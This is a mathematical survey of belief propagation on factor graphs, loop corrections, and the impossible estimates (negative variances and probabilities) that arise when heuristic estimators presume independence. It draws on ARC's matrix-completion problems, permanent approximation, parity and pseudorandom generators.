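A factor graph represents a probability distribution that is a product of functions, called factors, each of which depends on only some of the variables. It has a node for each variable and each factor, and a line joins each factor to the variables it depends on. In the Ising model, each coupling gives a factor exp(Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ) with lines to two spins, and each field gives a factor exp(hᵢsᵢ) with a line to one. In a logic circuit, each gate gives a factor that equals 1 if the gate's output is correct for its inputs and 0 otherwise.

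The sum-product algorithm passes messages along these lines in both directions. A message is a list of numbers, one for each possible value of the variable at one end of the line. The steps are:

1. Set every number in every message to 1.
2. For the message from a variable to a factor, multiply together the messages to that variable from all its other factors.
3. For the message from a factor to a variable, multiply the factor by the messages from its other variables, then sum over all the values of those other variables.
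4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the messages stop changing.
5. To estimate a variable's probabilities, multiply together all the messages to it and rescale the result to add up to 1. These estimates are called beliefs.

The joint belief for the variables in a factor is the factor times the messages from those variables, again rescaled.

In a chain of three spins with no fields and t = tanh J = 0.5 for each coupling, e²ᴶ equals 3, so each coupling favours agreement over disagreement by 3 to 1. If we fix s₁ = +1, the message to s₂ gives +1 a weight of 3 and −1 a weight of 1, so the mean of s₂ is 0.5. For s₃, the weight of +1 is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and the weight of −1 is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so its mean is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25.

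In general, a coupling multiplies a message's mean by t. When two messages with means m and m′ arrive at the same spin, their combined mean is (m + m′)/(1 + mm′).

### Why the result is exact on a tree

Removing a variable from a tree leaves a separate branch for each of the variable's factors. Once we fix the variable's value, the total weight of all configurations is therefore the product of the branches' sums. The message from each factor is exactly its branch's sum, which the algorithm computes from the sums of smaller branches further out. The work therefore grows with the number of factors instead of the number of configurations.

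Cumulant propagation makes a single forward pass and tracks unconditional moments, so it cannot use this kind of independence. Suppose a spin s₀ has no field and four neighbours, each coupled only to s₀. Given s₀, the neighbours are independent and each has mean ts₀, so the average of their product is t⁴, or 0.0625 at t = 0.5. When s₀ is not fixed, every pair of neighbours has covariance t². An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would give 3t⁴, three times too high. To get t⁴, it would also need the fourth-order cumulant, −2t⁴.

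The exact belief propagation rules are impractical for a factor with many variables, such as a neuron with hundreds of inputs, because summing over n two-valued variables generally takes 2ⁿ terms.

### A ring of three spins

Adding a third coupling, between s₁ and s₃, closes the chain into a ring. With no fields, every message stays uniform, so the joint belief for s₁ and s₂ is just their coupling factor. This makes agreement three times as likely as disagreement, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

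We can check this by summing over all eight configurations. If the six with unequal spins each have weight 1, the two with all spins equal each have weight 9, so the total weight is 24. Neighbours s₁ and s₂ agree in configurations with total weight 20 and disagree in those with total weight 4. The true correlation is therefore (20 − 4)/24, or 0.667.

Belief propagation has missed the path through s₃. Apart from their direct coupling, s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of t² = 0.25 because both interact with s₃, but the algorithm presumes that this correlation is zero. Combining the two paths gives the exact answer:

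(t + t²)/(1 + t³) = 0.75/1.125 = 0.667.

The same thing happens in a logic circuit with reconvergent fan-out. If none of the gates' outputs are known, the messages from gates back to their inputs are constant, and the forward messages follow the ordinary gate rules. Belief propagation therefore gives 7/16 for the earlier circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c), as those rules did, instead of the correct 3/8.

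### Counting the same evidence twice

On the ring without fields, belief propagation still gives the correct mean for each spin. With a field on s₁ alone, where tanh h = 0.5, the true mean of s₁ is 0.5, but belief propagation gives 0.596. The field's effect travels around the ring in both directions and returns to s₁, where belief propagation counts it as new evidence.

*Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) explains this by unrolling the ring into a long chain that repeats the spins in order, with a copy of the field at every copy of s₁. Belief propagation on the ring gives the exact answer for this chain. Distant copies usually have little influence, so the messages converge, but the nearby copies make the beliefs too confident.

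For a single loop of two-valued variables, Weiss also found an exact correction. If changes in the messages shrink by a factor r on each trip around the loop, the true mean is the estimated mean times (1 − r)/(1 + r). Here r is 0.088, so the true mean is 0.596 × 0.839 = 0.500. Quick convergence therefore indicates a small error. It also follows that the estimated mean always has the right sign for variables in the loop, though not necessarily for variables outside it.

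### The Bethe free energy

Belief propagation also gives an estimate of log Z. Yedidia and colleagues show that it comes from an approximation that the physicist Hans Bethe introduced for magnets in 1935:

log Z ≈ Σₐ E[log fₐ] + Σₐ H(bₐ) − Σᵢ (dᵢ − 1)H(bᵢ).

Here bₐ is the joint belief for the variables in factor a, bᵢ is the belief for variable i, H is entropy, and dᵢ is the number of factors that contain variable i. The last term is needed because the factor entropies count each variable dᵢ times. The Bethe free energy is the negative of the right-hand side. It is exact on a tree if the beliefs are correct. On the ring without fields, it gives log Z = 2.511, while the true value is 2.629.

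Yedidia and colleagues proved that, when every factor is strictly positive, the fixed points of belief propagation are exactly the points inside the allowed region where the Bethe free energy is stationary. This explains why the algorithm can give sensible answers on networks with loops. It also means that at least one fixed point exists, though the messages may not converge to one.

Belief propagation can have several fixed points, as naive mean field can. For four spins with no fields and the same positive coupling J between every pair, the true means are always 0. Once J exceeds 0.549, however, belief propagation has two stable solutions, one with all four means positive and one with all four negative. Naive mean field has the same error once J exceeds 0.333.

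Unlike naive mean field, the Bethe approximation does not guarantee a lower bound on log Z, because its beliefs may not be the marginals of any joint distribution. Yedidia and colleagues give the example of a ring of three variables in which two couplings favour agreement by 4 to 1 and the third, between s₂ and s₃, favours disagreement by 4 to 1. Belief propagation gives each favoured outcome a probability of 0.8. But if s₂ and s₃ differ, s₁ must differ from one of them. Belief propagation gives each of those two disagreements a probability of 0.2, so a joint distribution that matched them would have s₂ and s₃ differ with probability at most 0.4, not 0.8.

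### Correcting for loops

**Generalized belief propagation** passes messages between groups of variables, called regions, that can contain whole loops. It adds up the entropies of the regions and subtracts those of their overlaps so that every variable and factor counts once. For the Ising model on a square grid, Yedidia and colleagues compare estimates of the critical temperature:

| Method | Critical temperature (in units of J) | Error |
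|---|---|---|
| Naive mean field | 4.000 | 76% |
| Bethe approximation | 2.885 | 27% |
| Regions of 2 × 2 spins | 2.426 | 7% |
| Exact | 2.269 | – |

They also tested dozens of 10 × 10 grids with random couplings and weak random fields. Generalized belief propagation converged to accurate answers on all of them, while the ordinary algorithm usually failed to converge. But larger regions can give worse results. If every pair of spins can interact and the regions are all the groups of three spins, the entropy formula is wrong even when all the interactions are zero. With six or more spins, it assigns more entropy to a system whose spins are always equal than to one whose spins are independent coin flips.

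More recent methods compute each message from a larger neighbourhood. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) proves that its version is exact once the neighbourhoods are large enough for the longest loop. Finding the length of that loop is NP-hard, so in practice the user has to choose a size, and convergence is not guaranteed for smaller neighbourhoods.

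**The loop series** starts from the belief-propagation estimate of Z and adds a correction for each loop. Chertkov and Chernyak, in *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs*, proved that

Z = Z_BP × (1 + Σ r(C)),

where the sum runs over every part of the factor graph that has no loose ends. These parts can branch, so even a small graph with four variables and four factors can have fourteen of them. For a single loop of spins, the pairwise formula in *Loop series expansion with propagation diagrams* (2008) reduces to the product of the estimated correlations around the loop. On the ring without fields this is t³ = 0.125, and multiplying Z_BP by 1.125 gives the exact Z. Differentiating log Z with respect to one coupling then recovers the correlation of 0.667. With the field on s₁, the loop term is 0.088, the same number as Weiss's r.

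The series is finite, but the number of terms can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Several recent papers look for ways around this in tensor networks, which are arrays of numbers linked by shared indices:

- *Beyond Belief Propagation* (2025) groups the loops into a cluster expansion. In its Ising tests, the average contribution of a loop shrinks exponentially with its length and is largest near the Bethe critical temperature.
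- *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation* (2026) also uses a cluster expansion, because the original loop series does not generally converge quickly.
- *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (2026) estimates the sum by sampling loops at random. This works when all the couplings are positive, since every term is then non-negative and can serve as a sampling probability.

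**Conditioning on a cut set** means fixing enough variables to break every loop, running belief propagation for each combination of their values, and averaging the results with the right weights. Fixing s₁ turns the ring into a chain, where belief propagation gives the exact correlation of 0.667. Fixing k two-valued variables takes 2ᵏ runs, as with conditioning in logic circuits.

### Dense networks and approximate message passing

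When every spin has many weak couplings, belief propagation simplifies to the TAP equations. Let mⱼ→ᵢ be the mean that spin j would have without its coupling to spin i. For weak couplings, the message from j acts on i like a field of strength Jᵢⱼmⱼ→ᵢ, so

mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ→ᵢ).

Spin i's influence shifts j's mean by about Jᵢⱼmᵢ(1 − mⱼ²), so mⱼ→ᵢ is about mⱼ minus this amount. Substituting this approximation gives the TAP equation. The subtracted amounts produce its reaction term, −mᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²). The algorithm then needs to store only N means instead of about N² messages.

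Approximate message passing solves these equations by iteration, but it takes the mᵢ in the reaction term from one iteration earlier than the other means in the update, because spin i's influence takes one step to reach its neighbours and another to return. If the couplings are independent random draws and the system is large, this delay makes the total field on a typical spin nearly Gaussian at each step, as if the couplings had been drawn afresh. The field's variance then follows a recursion like the one for signals in a deep random network. Statisticians use the same method, with other functions in place of tanh, for regression and for recovering sparse signals. The method can diverge when the matrix of couplings is far from random.

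### Errors measured against exact answers

*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013) compared belief propagation with exact calculations on four networks with many loops. On three of them it always converged, after an average of 9 to 15 iterations, and its beliefs correlated well with the true probabilities. The fourth was QMR-DT, a medical network that links about 600 diseases to 4,000 findings. The beliefs for nearly all the diseases oscillated between two values in all four patient cases, and averaging the two values gave poor estimates. The low prior probabilities of the diseases, typically about one in a thousand, seem to have been part of the cause. When Murphy and colleagues replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 1, the algorithm converged in all four cases and was accurate.

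*Loop corrections for approximate inference*, by Mooij and Kappen, reports numerical errors for ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients in intensive care. ALARM was also one of the three networks on which Murphy and colleagues had good results. The table shows the largest error in any single variable's probabilities, which is a stricter test than overall correlation.

| Method | Largest error | Time (seconds) |
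|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.203 | under 0.01 |
| Regions containing loops of up to 4 variables | 0.035 | 155 |
| Regions containing loops of up to 6 variables | 0.058 | 84,913 |
| Loop-corrected belief propagation | 0.00003 | 24 |

Mooij and Kappen developed the loop-corrected version. For each variable, it removes that variable and its factors, then runs belief propagation once for every combination of the neighbours' values. These runs show how the rest of the network correlates the neighbours. The method then adjusts the results for different variables to make them consistent. It is exact for a network with one loop, and in many of the experiments its error was roughly the square of the ordinary algorithm's error. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, so the method suits only sparse networks.

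An earlier version by Montanari and Rizzo describes the neighbours by their means and covariances and sets higher cumulants to zero. In Mooij and Kappen's tests it was accurate for weak couplings, but it converged less often as the couplings grew stronger, and eventually not at all. They suspect that using cumulants causes this, because a fixed covariance limits which means are possible. For example, two spins with a covariance of 0.9 cannot both have a mean of 0.5, since each would then have a variance of 0.75 and their covariance could not exceed that.

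## Impossible estimates: negative squares and probabilities outside zero to one

Setting an untracked correlation to zero can contradict the correlations an estimator tracks. When it does, no set of random variables fits the resulting summary, and the estimator may give a negative average for a square or a negative probability. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues said their research priority for formalising the presumption of independence was to find an algorithm without this fault.

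### A missing covariance

Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimator tracks Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z). Expanding the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to zero makes the estimate −1.2. But X and Z must be correlated, because both follow Y so closely. Given the two known covariances, the third must lie between 0.62 and 1, so the true average lies between 0.04 and 0.8.

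Negative probabilities arise in the same way. Let x, y and z be fair bits, where x equals y 95% of the time and y equals z 95% of the time. An estimator that presumes x and z are independent will estimate that they are equal 50% of the time. These three figures imply that y differs from both x and z with probability (1 + 0.5 − 0.95 − 0.95)/2 = −0.2, and that y matches at least one of them with probability 1.2.

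An estimator could avoid this by tracking every covariance, but it saves time by leaving some out. Christiano and colleagues study the simplest case, a circuit with only linear steps. It multiplies m independent standard normal inputs by a matrix A to get m intermediate values, then those by a matrix B to get m outputs. The task is to find the variance of every output. An exact calculation multiplies the two matrices, which takes about m³ operations by the ordinary method. A sparse estimate computes the covariances of only about m pairs of intermediate values and treats the rest as zero, which takes about m² operations. At m = 1,000, that is roughly a million operations instead of a billion.

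The sparse estimate can be very good when each row of A is a small random rotation of the row before, because covariances then shrink exponentially with the distance between rows, and the pairs near the diagonal contain most of the total. But if every intermediate value has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, tracking only neighbours gives the output y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ an impossible variance of 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. With 100 alternating terms, the estimate is −78.2.

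### Missing higher cumulants

The same thing can happen with a single variable. Let X have mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0, and suppose the estimator sets the untracked sixth cumulant to 0. The partition formula gives E[X⁴] = 3 + 100 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515, so

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use the fourth cumulant, 100, where the formula requires the fourth moment, 103. This error does not change the conclusion.

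Distributions with these first five cumulants do exist. One example is a variable that equals 0 with probability 102/103 and otherwise equals √103 or −√103 with equal probability. Its sixth cumulant is 9,094, the smallest possible given the first five, so zero is a very poor guess.

A fourth cumulant of 100 is extreme, but ordinary variables can also produce impossible estimates. A fair coin flip X with values +1 and −1 has a fourth cumulant of −2. Setting its sixth cumulant to zero gives the estimate E[X⁶] = 15 − 30 = −15, although X⁶ always equals 1.

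### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

In the late 1930s, Józef Marcinkiewicz proved the rule mentioned earlier, that a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above order 2 must have infinitely many non-zero cumulants.

The proof uses the average of eˢˣ, where X is the random variable and s is a number. The logarithm of this average is the series κ₁s + κ₂s²/2! + κ₃s³/3! + …, where κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … are the cumulants of X. Suppose the series stops at a term csᵈ, with d at least 3.

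1. The average also makes sense for complex s. If s has real part a, then eˢˣ has the same absolute value as eᵃˣ, so the average at s can't be larger in absolute value than the average at a.
2. Let s have length r and make an angle θ with the real axis. When r is large, the last term of the series dominates. The logarithm of the average's absolute value is then about crᵈcos(dθ) at s and crᵈ(cos θ)ᵈ at a.
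3. If c is positive, choose θ = 2π/d. Then cos(dθ) = 1, which is greater than (cos θ)ᵈ, so the average is larger at s than at a. This contradicts the first step.
4. If c is negative, θ = π/d gives a contradiction in the same way.

At d = 2 with c positive, no angle gives a contradiction, and the distribution is Gaussian.

The theorem does not specify how high a polynomial's degree must be before an impossible summary produces an absurd estimate. Take a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 whose only other non-zero cumulant is the fourth. If that cumulant is between −0.62 and 9.6, the square of every polynomial of degree 3 or less gets a non-negative estimate. A Laplace distribution with its cumulants truncated after the fourth, which is 3, passes this test, while the coin flip fails it. Small higher cumulants, like those in wide random networks, therefore cause less trouble than the theorem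 might suggest, at least for polynomials of low degree.

### Clipping and full covariance tracking

The crudest repair is to replace any negative estimate of a square with zero. Christiano and colleagues reject this because it discards the information behind the estimate and breaks linearity. In the example with X, Y and Z, the separate estimates for the terms of the expanded square still add up to −1.2, which is inconsistent with an estimate of 0 for the square. Zero is also impossible here, because it would require Cov(X, Z) = 0.6, just below the lowest value that the other covariances allow.

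Ignoring the correlations that lead to impossible estimates is no better. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. Cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1. An estimator could avoid some impossible results by ignoring the covariances and estimating 0 instead. But Christiano and colleagues regard the two covariances as strong evidence about the product, and worry that an estimator that discards such evidence would discard nearly everything.

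At order 2, tracking every covariance ensures that no linear combination of the tracked values has a negative variance, because the means and covariances describe a real Gaussian distribution. The square of a higher-degree polynomial can still get a negative estimate if the circuit computes it in expanded form. For a standard normal input z, the true average of (z³ − 3z)² is 6. If a circuit computes z³ − 3z and squares it, the full covariance rules also give 6. But if it computes the expanded form z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z², squaring z³ to get z⁶ and z² to get z⁴, the rules give 3 − 18 + 9 = −6.

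### Filling gaps by maximum entropy

Instead of setting a missing covariance to zero, an estimator can choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the known values. For X, Y and Z this gives

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81,

and E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] becomes 0.42. The formula amounts to presuming that X and Z are independent once Y is known. This agrees with a second heuristic of Tao's, which Christiano and colleagues quote: if some data explains a known correlation, presume independence given that data.

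In the chain of five variables, the same rule gives two variables k steps apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ. Instead of computing all of these covariances, one can add the variables in order and track only the running total's variance V and its covariance C with the latest variable. Adding the next variable with sign s = ±1 changes V to V + 1 + 1.8sC and C to 0.9C + s. Starting from V = C = 1, V becomes 0.2, 1.02, 0.382 and finally 1.056, whereas the sparse estimate was −2.2. For 100 variables, the final V is 5.8, whereas the sparse estimate was −78.2.

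This takes time proportional to the length of the chain, and Christiano and colleagues say that a similar calculation works whenever the known covariances form a tree. They did not know whether it extends to other patterns.

A maximum-entropy distribution may not exist when higher moments are specified. In the example with a fourth cumulant of 100, let X be standard normal except for a tiny probability ε of being close to (100/ε)^(1/4) or its negative. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of a standard normal, which is the highest possible with variance 1. The fourth moment stays near 103, but the sixth grows without limit, from about a million when ε is one in a million to about 100 million when ε is one in ten billion. Maximising entropy therefore gives no finite estimate of the sixth cumulant.

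Sometimes the distribution exists but is hard to compute. If an estimator knows the joint distribution of each set of five variables out of six, but not the sixth-order cumulant of all six, a maximum-entropy answer exists. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate it in polynomial time.

### Sum-of-squares constraints

Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that accepts every such proof, and think that finding one would be a major step towards formalising the presumption of independence. In the linear circuit, this means filling in the missing covariances so that the whole matrix M is positive semidefinite. The estimated variance of the combination with coefficients v, which is vᵀMv, is then non-negative for every v.

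ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two versions of this problem in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*. Both start from m known entries of an n × n matrix:

- Decide whether any positive semidefinite matrix has those entries, which include the whole diagonal.
- Given A and m entries of AAᵀ, find some positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted each answer in time proportional to nm, apart from logarithmic factors, and would accept eigenvalues as low as −ε for a small ε. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody sent a complete solution, and ARC awarded three partial prizes of $500.

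Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, later solved both problems, but with a running time that depends polynomially on 1/ε, whereas ARC wanted a logarithmic dependence. The method treats each problem as a semidefinite program, an optimisation over positive semidefinite matrices, and repeatedly finds the top eigenvector of a sparse matrix. Each further decimal digit of precision multiplies the bound on the running time by at least 10 for the first problem and about 100 for the second. With a logarithmic dependence, extra digits would add very little to the running time.

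Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, found a more basic obstacle for logic circuits. Unless P = PP, which would make #P-complete counting problems easy, no polynomial-time estimator can have all three of these properties:

- **Linearity:** the estimate for a circuit is the average of its estimates with any one input fixed at 0 and at 1.
- **Respect for proofs:** if the estimator receives a proof of a linear inequality between output probabilities, its estimates obey that inequality.
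- **Boundedness:** every estimate is between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a formula with k clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true. Extra input bits decide which literals are negated. A short proof shows that, over all inputs including these extra bits, the formula is true with probability exactly (7/8)ᵏ. Another 8k short proofs show that the output is 0 whenever a particular clause fails. Suppose an estimator with the three properties is given all these proofs. By linearity, its estimates on the inputs that break a clause must average 0, and since none can be negative, all of them are 0. Its estimates on the remaining inputs are at most 1, so they must all be exactly 1 for the overall average to be (7/8)ᵏ. The estimator is therefore right on every input. One could then fix the extra bits to produce any chosen formula and use the estimator to count the assignments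 that satisfy it, which is a #P-complete problem.

Neyman also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that has the first two properties. It uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy every proved inequality, but it picks arbitrarily among the possible solutions. Taking the centre of the allowed region is less arbitrary but makes the estimates depend on irrelevant facts. For example, if nothing is known about three circuits, each gets an estimate of 1/2. Each estimate rises to 14/25 after adding the inequalities that always hold between the circuits' probabilities and the probability of their AND.

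These results led ARC to stop expecting an estimator to fill in a matrix so that every variance is non-negative. ARC now asks only that the estimate of vᵀMv be non-negative once the estimator has received a proof of this for that particular v. Under this weaker rule, −1.2 is an acceptable estimate for (X − 2Y + Z)² until the estimator receives the one-line proof that this square cannot be negative. The new estimate must then be non-negative, but the rule doesn't determine its value.

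### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

Christiano and colleagues offer a harder test case. The permanent of an n × n matrix A is the sum of the n! products formed by picking one entry from each row and column. If A is positive semidefinite, its permanent can be written as a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. But an argument may include only some of the n! products, and these can have a negative total.

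For example, let A be the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Its permanent is 1 + 3 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/8 = 1.5. An argument that includes only the two terms equal to −1/8 gives an estimate of −0.25. Reporting 0 instead would mean guessing that the other four terms cancel these two.

Nearly the same sum arises when cumulant propagation estimates E[(X₁…Xₙ)²] for Gaussian variables with covariance matrix A, except that each term is multiplied by 2^(n − c), where c is the number of cycles in the term's permutation. (Christiano and colleagues print 2^c, which would make E[X²] twice the variance.) With these factors, the two negative terms in the example contribute −1 to a true value of 1.5.

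When the listed permutations commute, Christiano and colleagues can use a maximum-entropy estimate that is better than 0. They knew of no reasonable estimate for other lists.

Later work has settled the related question of how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the permanent without any list of terms. The best method known in 2022, from *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017), was accurate to within a factor of about 4.84ⁿ. Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices*, improved this slightly and proved that achieving a factor below about 1.78ⁿ is NP-hard. Anari and Ebrahimnejad (2026), in *Optimal e^((γ+o(1))n)-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices*, then reached 1.78ⁿ, with a proof that GPT 5.5 Pro found from a single prompt. Their method gets an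 upper bound by solving a concave maximisation problem, and a lower bound by dividing the upper bound by about 1.78ⁿ. For the 3 × 3 example, the bounds are 4.86 and 0.86.

These bounds are always positive, but they don't show how to revise an estimate when someone points out particular terms. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to merge several heuristic estimates of the permanent for general matrices. Combining them by linear regression can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries. A formula that multiplies and divides the estimates avoids this, but its errors no longer average zero over the random matrices they considered. They knew of no natural method that avoids negative estimates for such matrices and also keeps the average error at zero.

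## Parity and pseudorandom functions

Parity, which is whether the number of 1s among some bits is even or odd, can lead to estimates that are almost as wrong as possible but, unlike a negative probability, look reasonable.

### Three signs that are independent in pairs

The earlier example of X, Y and XY has a more symmetrical form. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are independent fair signs (coin flips with values +1 and −1), the products s₁s₂, s₂s₃ and s₁s₃ are pairwise independent, but their product is s₁²s₂²s₃², which is always 1. Covariance propagation again estimates it as 0. *Favorite Theorems Limited Independence* (2014) gives the same example in bits, where one of the strings 000, 110, 101 and 011 is chosen uniformly at random. Any two positions take all four combinations with equal probability, but the number of 1s is always even.

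Dependence can first appear in a joint cumulant of any order. One example is n independent fair signs together with their product. Any n of these n + 1 variables are independent, so every joint cumulant of n or fewer distinct variables is zero. The product of all n + 1 is always 1, so its expectation is 1. In the partition formula for this expectation, every partition into two or more blocks contributes zero, so the joint cumulant of all n + 1 variables is 1.

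### Comparing two parity circuits

Suppose one circuit multiplies s₁ to sₙ from left to right, a second multiplies them from right to left, and a final gate multiplies the two results. The output is always 1.

With signs as inputs, Christiano and colleagues' Algorithm 1 has to find the covariance of the two circuits' results. Each time it applies the product rule to the second circuit, it replaces a running product with its two factors, which raises the order of the cumulant by one. This eventually leads to the order-(n + 1) joint cumulant of s₁, …, sₙ and the first circuit's result. All other terms that arise are zero. If the algorithm tracks all cumulants up to order K, its estimate therefore equals 0 for every K up to n and 1 at K = n + 1.

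In terms of bits, the circuit checks whether two parities differ. They never do, but the estimated probability that they differ is 1/2. We can enlarge the error by splitting the input into 20 blocks, comparing two parity circuits on each block, and outputting 1 if any comparison finds a difference. The blocks share no inputs, so the estimate is 1 − 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.999999, while the true probability is 0.

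Fixing this by raising K takes a great deal of computation. With n = 10, the circuit of signs has 29 nodes and about 1.7 billion cumulants of order 11, while trying every possible input takes only 1,024 runs. But almost none of those cumulants matter. Algorithm 1 gets the right answer from just 29 cumulants of various orders, namely the ones that come up as it runs and the variances of the inputs. Christiano and colleagues point out that when the relevant cumulants are very large, tracking only a selected list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial. For logic circuits, they suggest tracking particular large parities.

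An algebraic argument is even faster. Each sign appears once in each half of the circuit, the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and the square of a sign is 1, so the signs multiply to 1. The same reasoning works for any circuit made only of XOR gates. One pass through the circuit is enough to find, for each wire, which inputs feed into it an odd number of times. If there are no such inputs for the output wire, the output is always 0. Otherwise it is a fair bit.

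This shortcut doesn't work with other gates. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two circuits built from Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third bit is 1, compute the same function. A single input is enough to prove that two circuits differ, but there is probably not always a short proof that they agree.

### Searching for a parity by measuring averages

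A short list of cumulants helps only if someone can find it. The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, shows how hard that can be using only averages. In one problem, a label y is the product of an unknown subset of n signs. The learner tries to identify the subset by choosing functions of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receiving each function's average to within a tolerance τ. It cannot look at individual examples.

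Since y has only two values, we can write the learner's function as h₀(x) + y·h₁(x). This function's average is E[h₀] plus the average of h₁ times the correct parity. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so the squares of their correlations with h₁ add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ. If the learner receives the answer E[h₀] every time, each query rules out at most 1/τ² parities, so the learner needs about τ²2ⁿ queries to find the right one. For 100 signs and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 10²⁴ queries.

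A learner that can look at individual examples needs only slightly more than 100 of them. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

The lower bound does not apply to an estimator that can read the circuit, which may be able to identify the subset of signs from the XOR gates. The bound does rule out measuring correlations on samples as a practical way to find which large parity matters.

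### Constant-depth circuits cannot detect high-order dependence

Many computations are unaffected by this kind of dependence. *Poly-logarithmic independence fools bounded-depth boolean circuits* defines n random bits as k-wise independent if every k of them are independent fair bits. Bun (2022), in *Bounded Independence Fools AC0*, notes that polynomials of degree k or less have exactly the same average on such bits as on fully independent ones. The averages match because each term involves at most k of the bits.

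Braverman (2009), in *Poly-logarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits*, proved a much less obvious result, which Linial and Nisan had conjectured in 1990. It concerns AC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed depth, a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, and AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. Suppose such a circuit has m gates and depth d, and its inputs are r-wise independent. The probability that it outputs 1 is then within ε of the value for fully independent fair bits, provided that r is at least

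O(log(m/ε))^(2d² + 7d + 3).

Tal (2017), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, reduced the exponent to O(d). Harsha and Srinivasan (2016), in *On Polynomial Approximations to AC0*, improved the dependence on ε by showing that (log m)^O(d) × log(1/ε) is enough. They also cite an example by Mansour in which (log m)^(d−1) × log(1/ε) is necessary, so the main remaining uncertainty is the constant in the exponent.

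These are statements about growth rates. Even if we take the hidden constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, Braverman's original formula gives about 10³⁰ for a circuit of depth 2 with 1,000 gates and ε = 0.01, which is more than the number of inputs in any real circuit.

The theorem does not apply to parity. The bits of a random n-bit string with an even number of 1s are (n − 1)-wise independent, but a parity circuit always outputs 0 on them, while on fully independent bits it outputs 1 half the time. The theorem therefore implies that no AC⁰ circuit can compute parity, which researchers already knew from other proofs.

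The theorem also requires exact independence. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) shows that it fails for bits that are only almost k-wise independent, so proving that the low-order correlations are small is not enough.

Braverman's theorem is about a circuit's inputs. It does not imply that cumulant propagation is accurate if it stops at order r, because the gates inside the circuit can depend on each other even when the inputs are fully independent. The theorem does provide a way to estimate the circuit's average output without randomness. Harsha and Srinivasan note that standard constructions produce suitable inputs from a seed of about (log m)^O(d) × log(1/ε) bits, so one can run the circuit on the input from every seed and average the results. For large circuits this takes far fewer than 2ⁿ runs, though still more than polynomially many.

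### Pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers want bits that look random to every efficient program, including those that can compute parity. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. A pseudorandom function is a function selected by a short secret key, whose outputs look random to any efficient program that can query it but does not have the key. Nobody has proved that either exists, but much of cryptography assumes that they do.

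Suppose a circuit runs a pseudorandom generator on a random seed and then applies an efficient test that accepts half of all strings. The presumption of independence estimates the circuit's average as 1/2. The generator's output bits are far from independent, since they all depend on the same short seed. But the true average must still be extremely close to 1/2, because any noticeable gap would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

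Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about SHA-256, a widely used function that turns its input into 256 bits. If the inputs of each operation are treated as independent, essentially every intermediate bit is a fair coin flip, and the chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It is easy to find arguments that change the estimated probability of a random input producing all zeros by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

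The difficulty comes with a test that has a secret built into it. Take a generator G that turns n bits into 2n, and a circuit that outputs 1 if G(seed) equals a fixed string y. There are two ways to choose y:

- If y is a random string, there is almost certainly no seed that produces it, so the circuit's average is 0.
- If someone made y by running G on a secret seed, the average is at least 2⁻ⁿ.

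The presumption of independence gives 2⁻²ⁿ in both cases. An efficient estimator that reliably distinguished the two cases without being given an argument would break the generator. So if secure generators exist, no efficient estimator can approximate every circuit's average to within a constant factor without such an argument.

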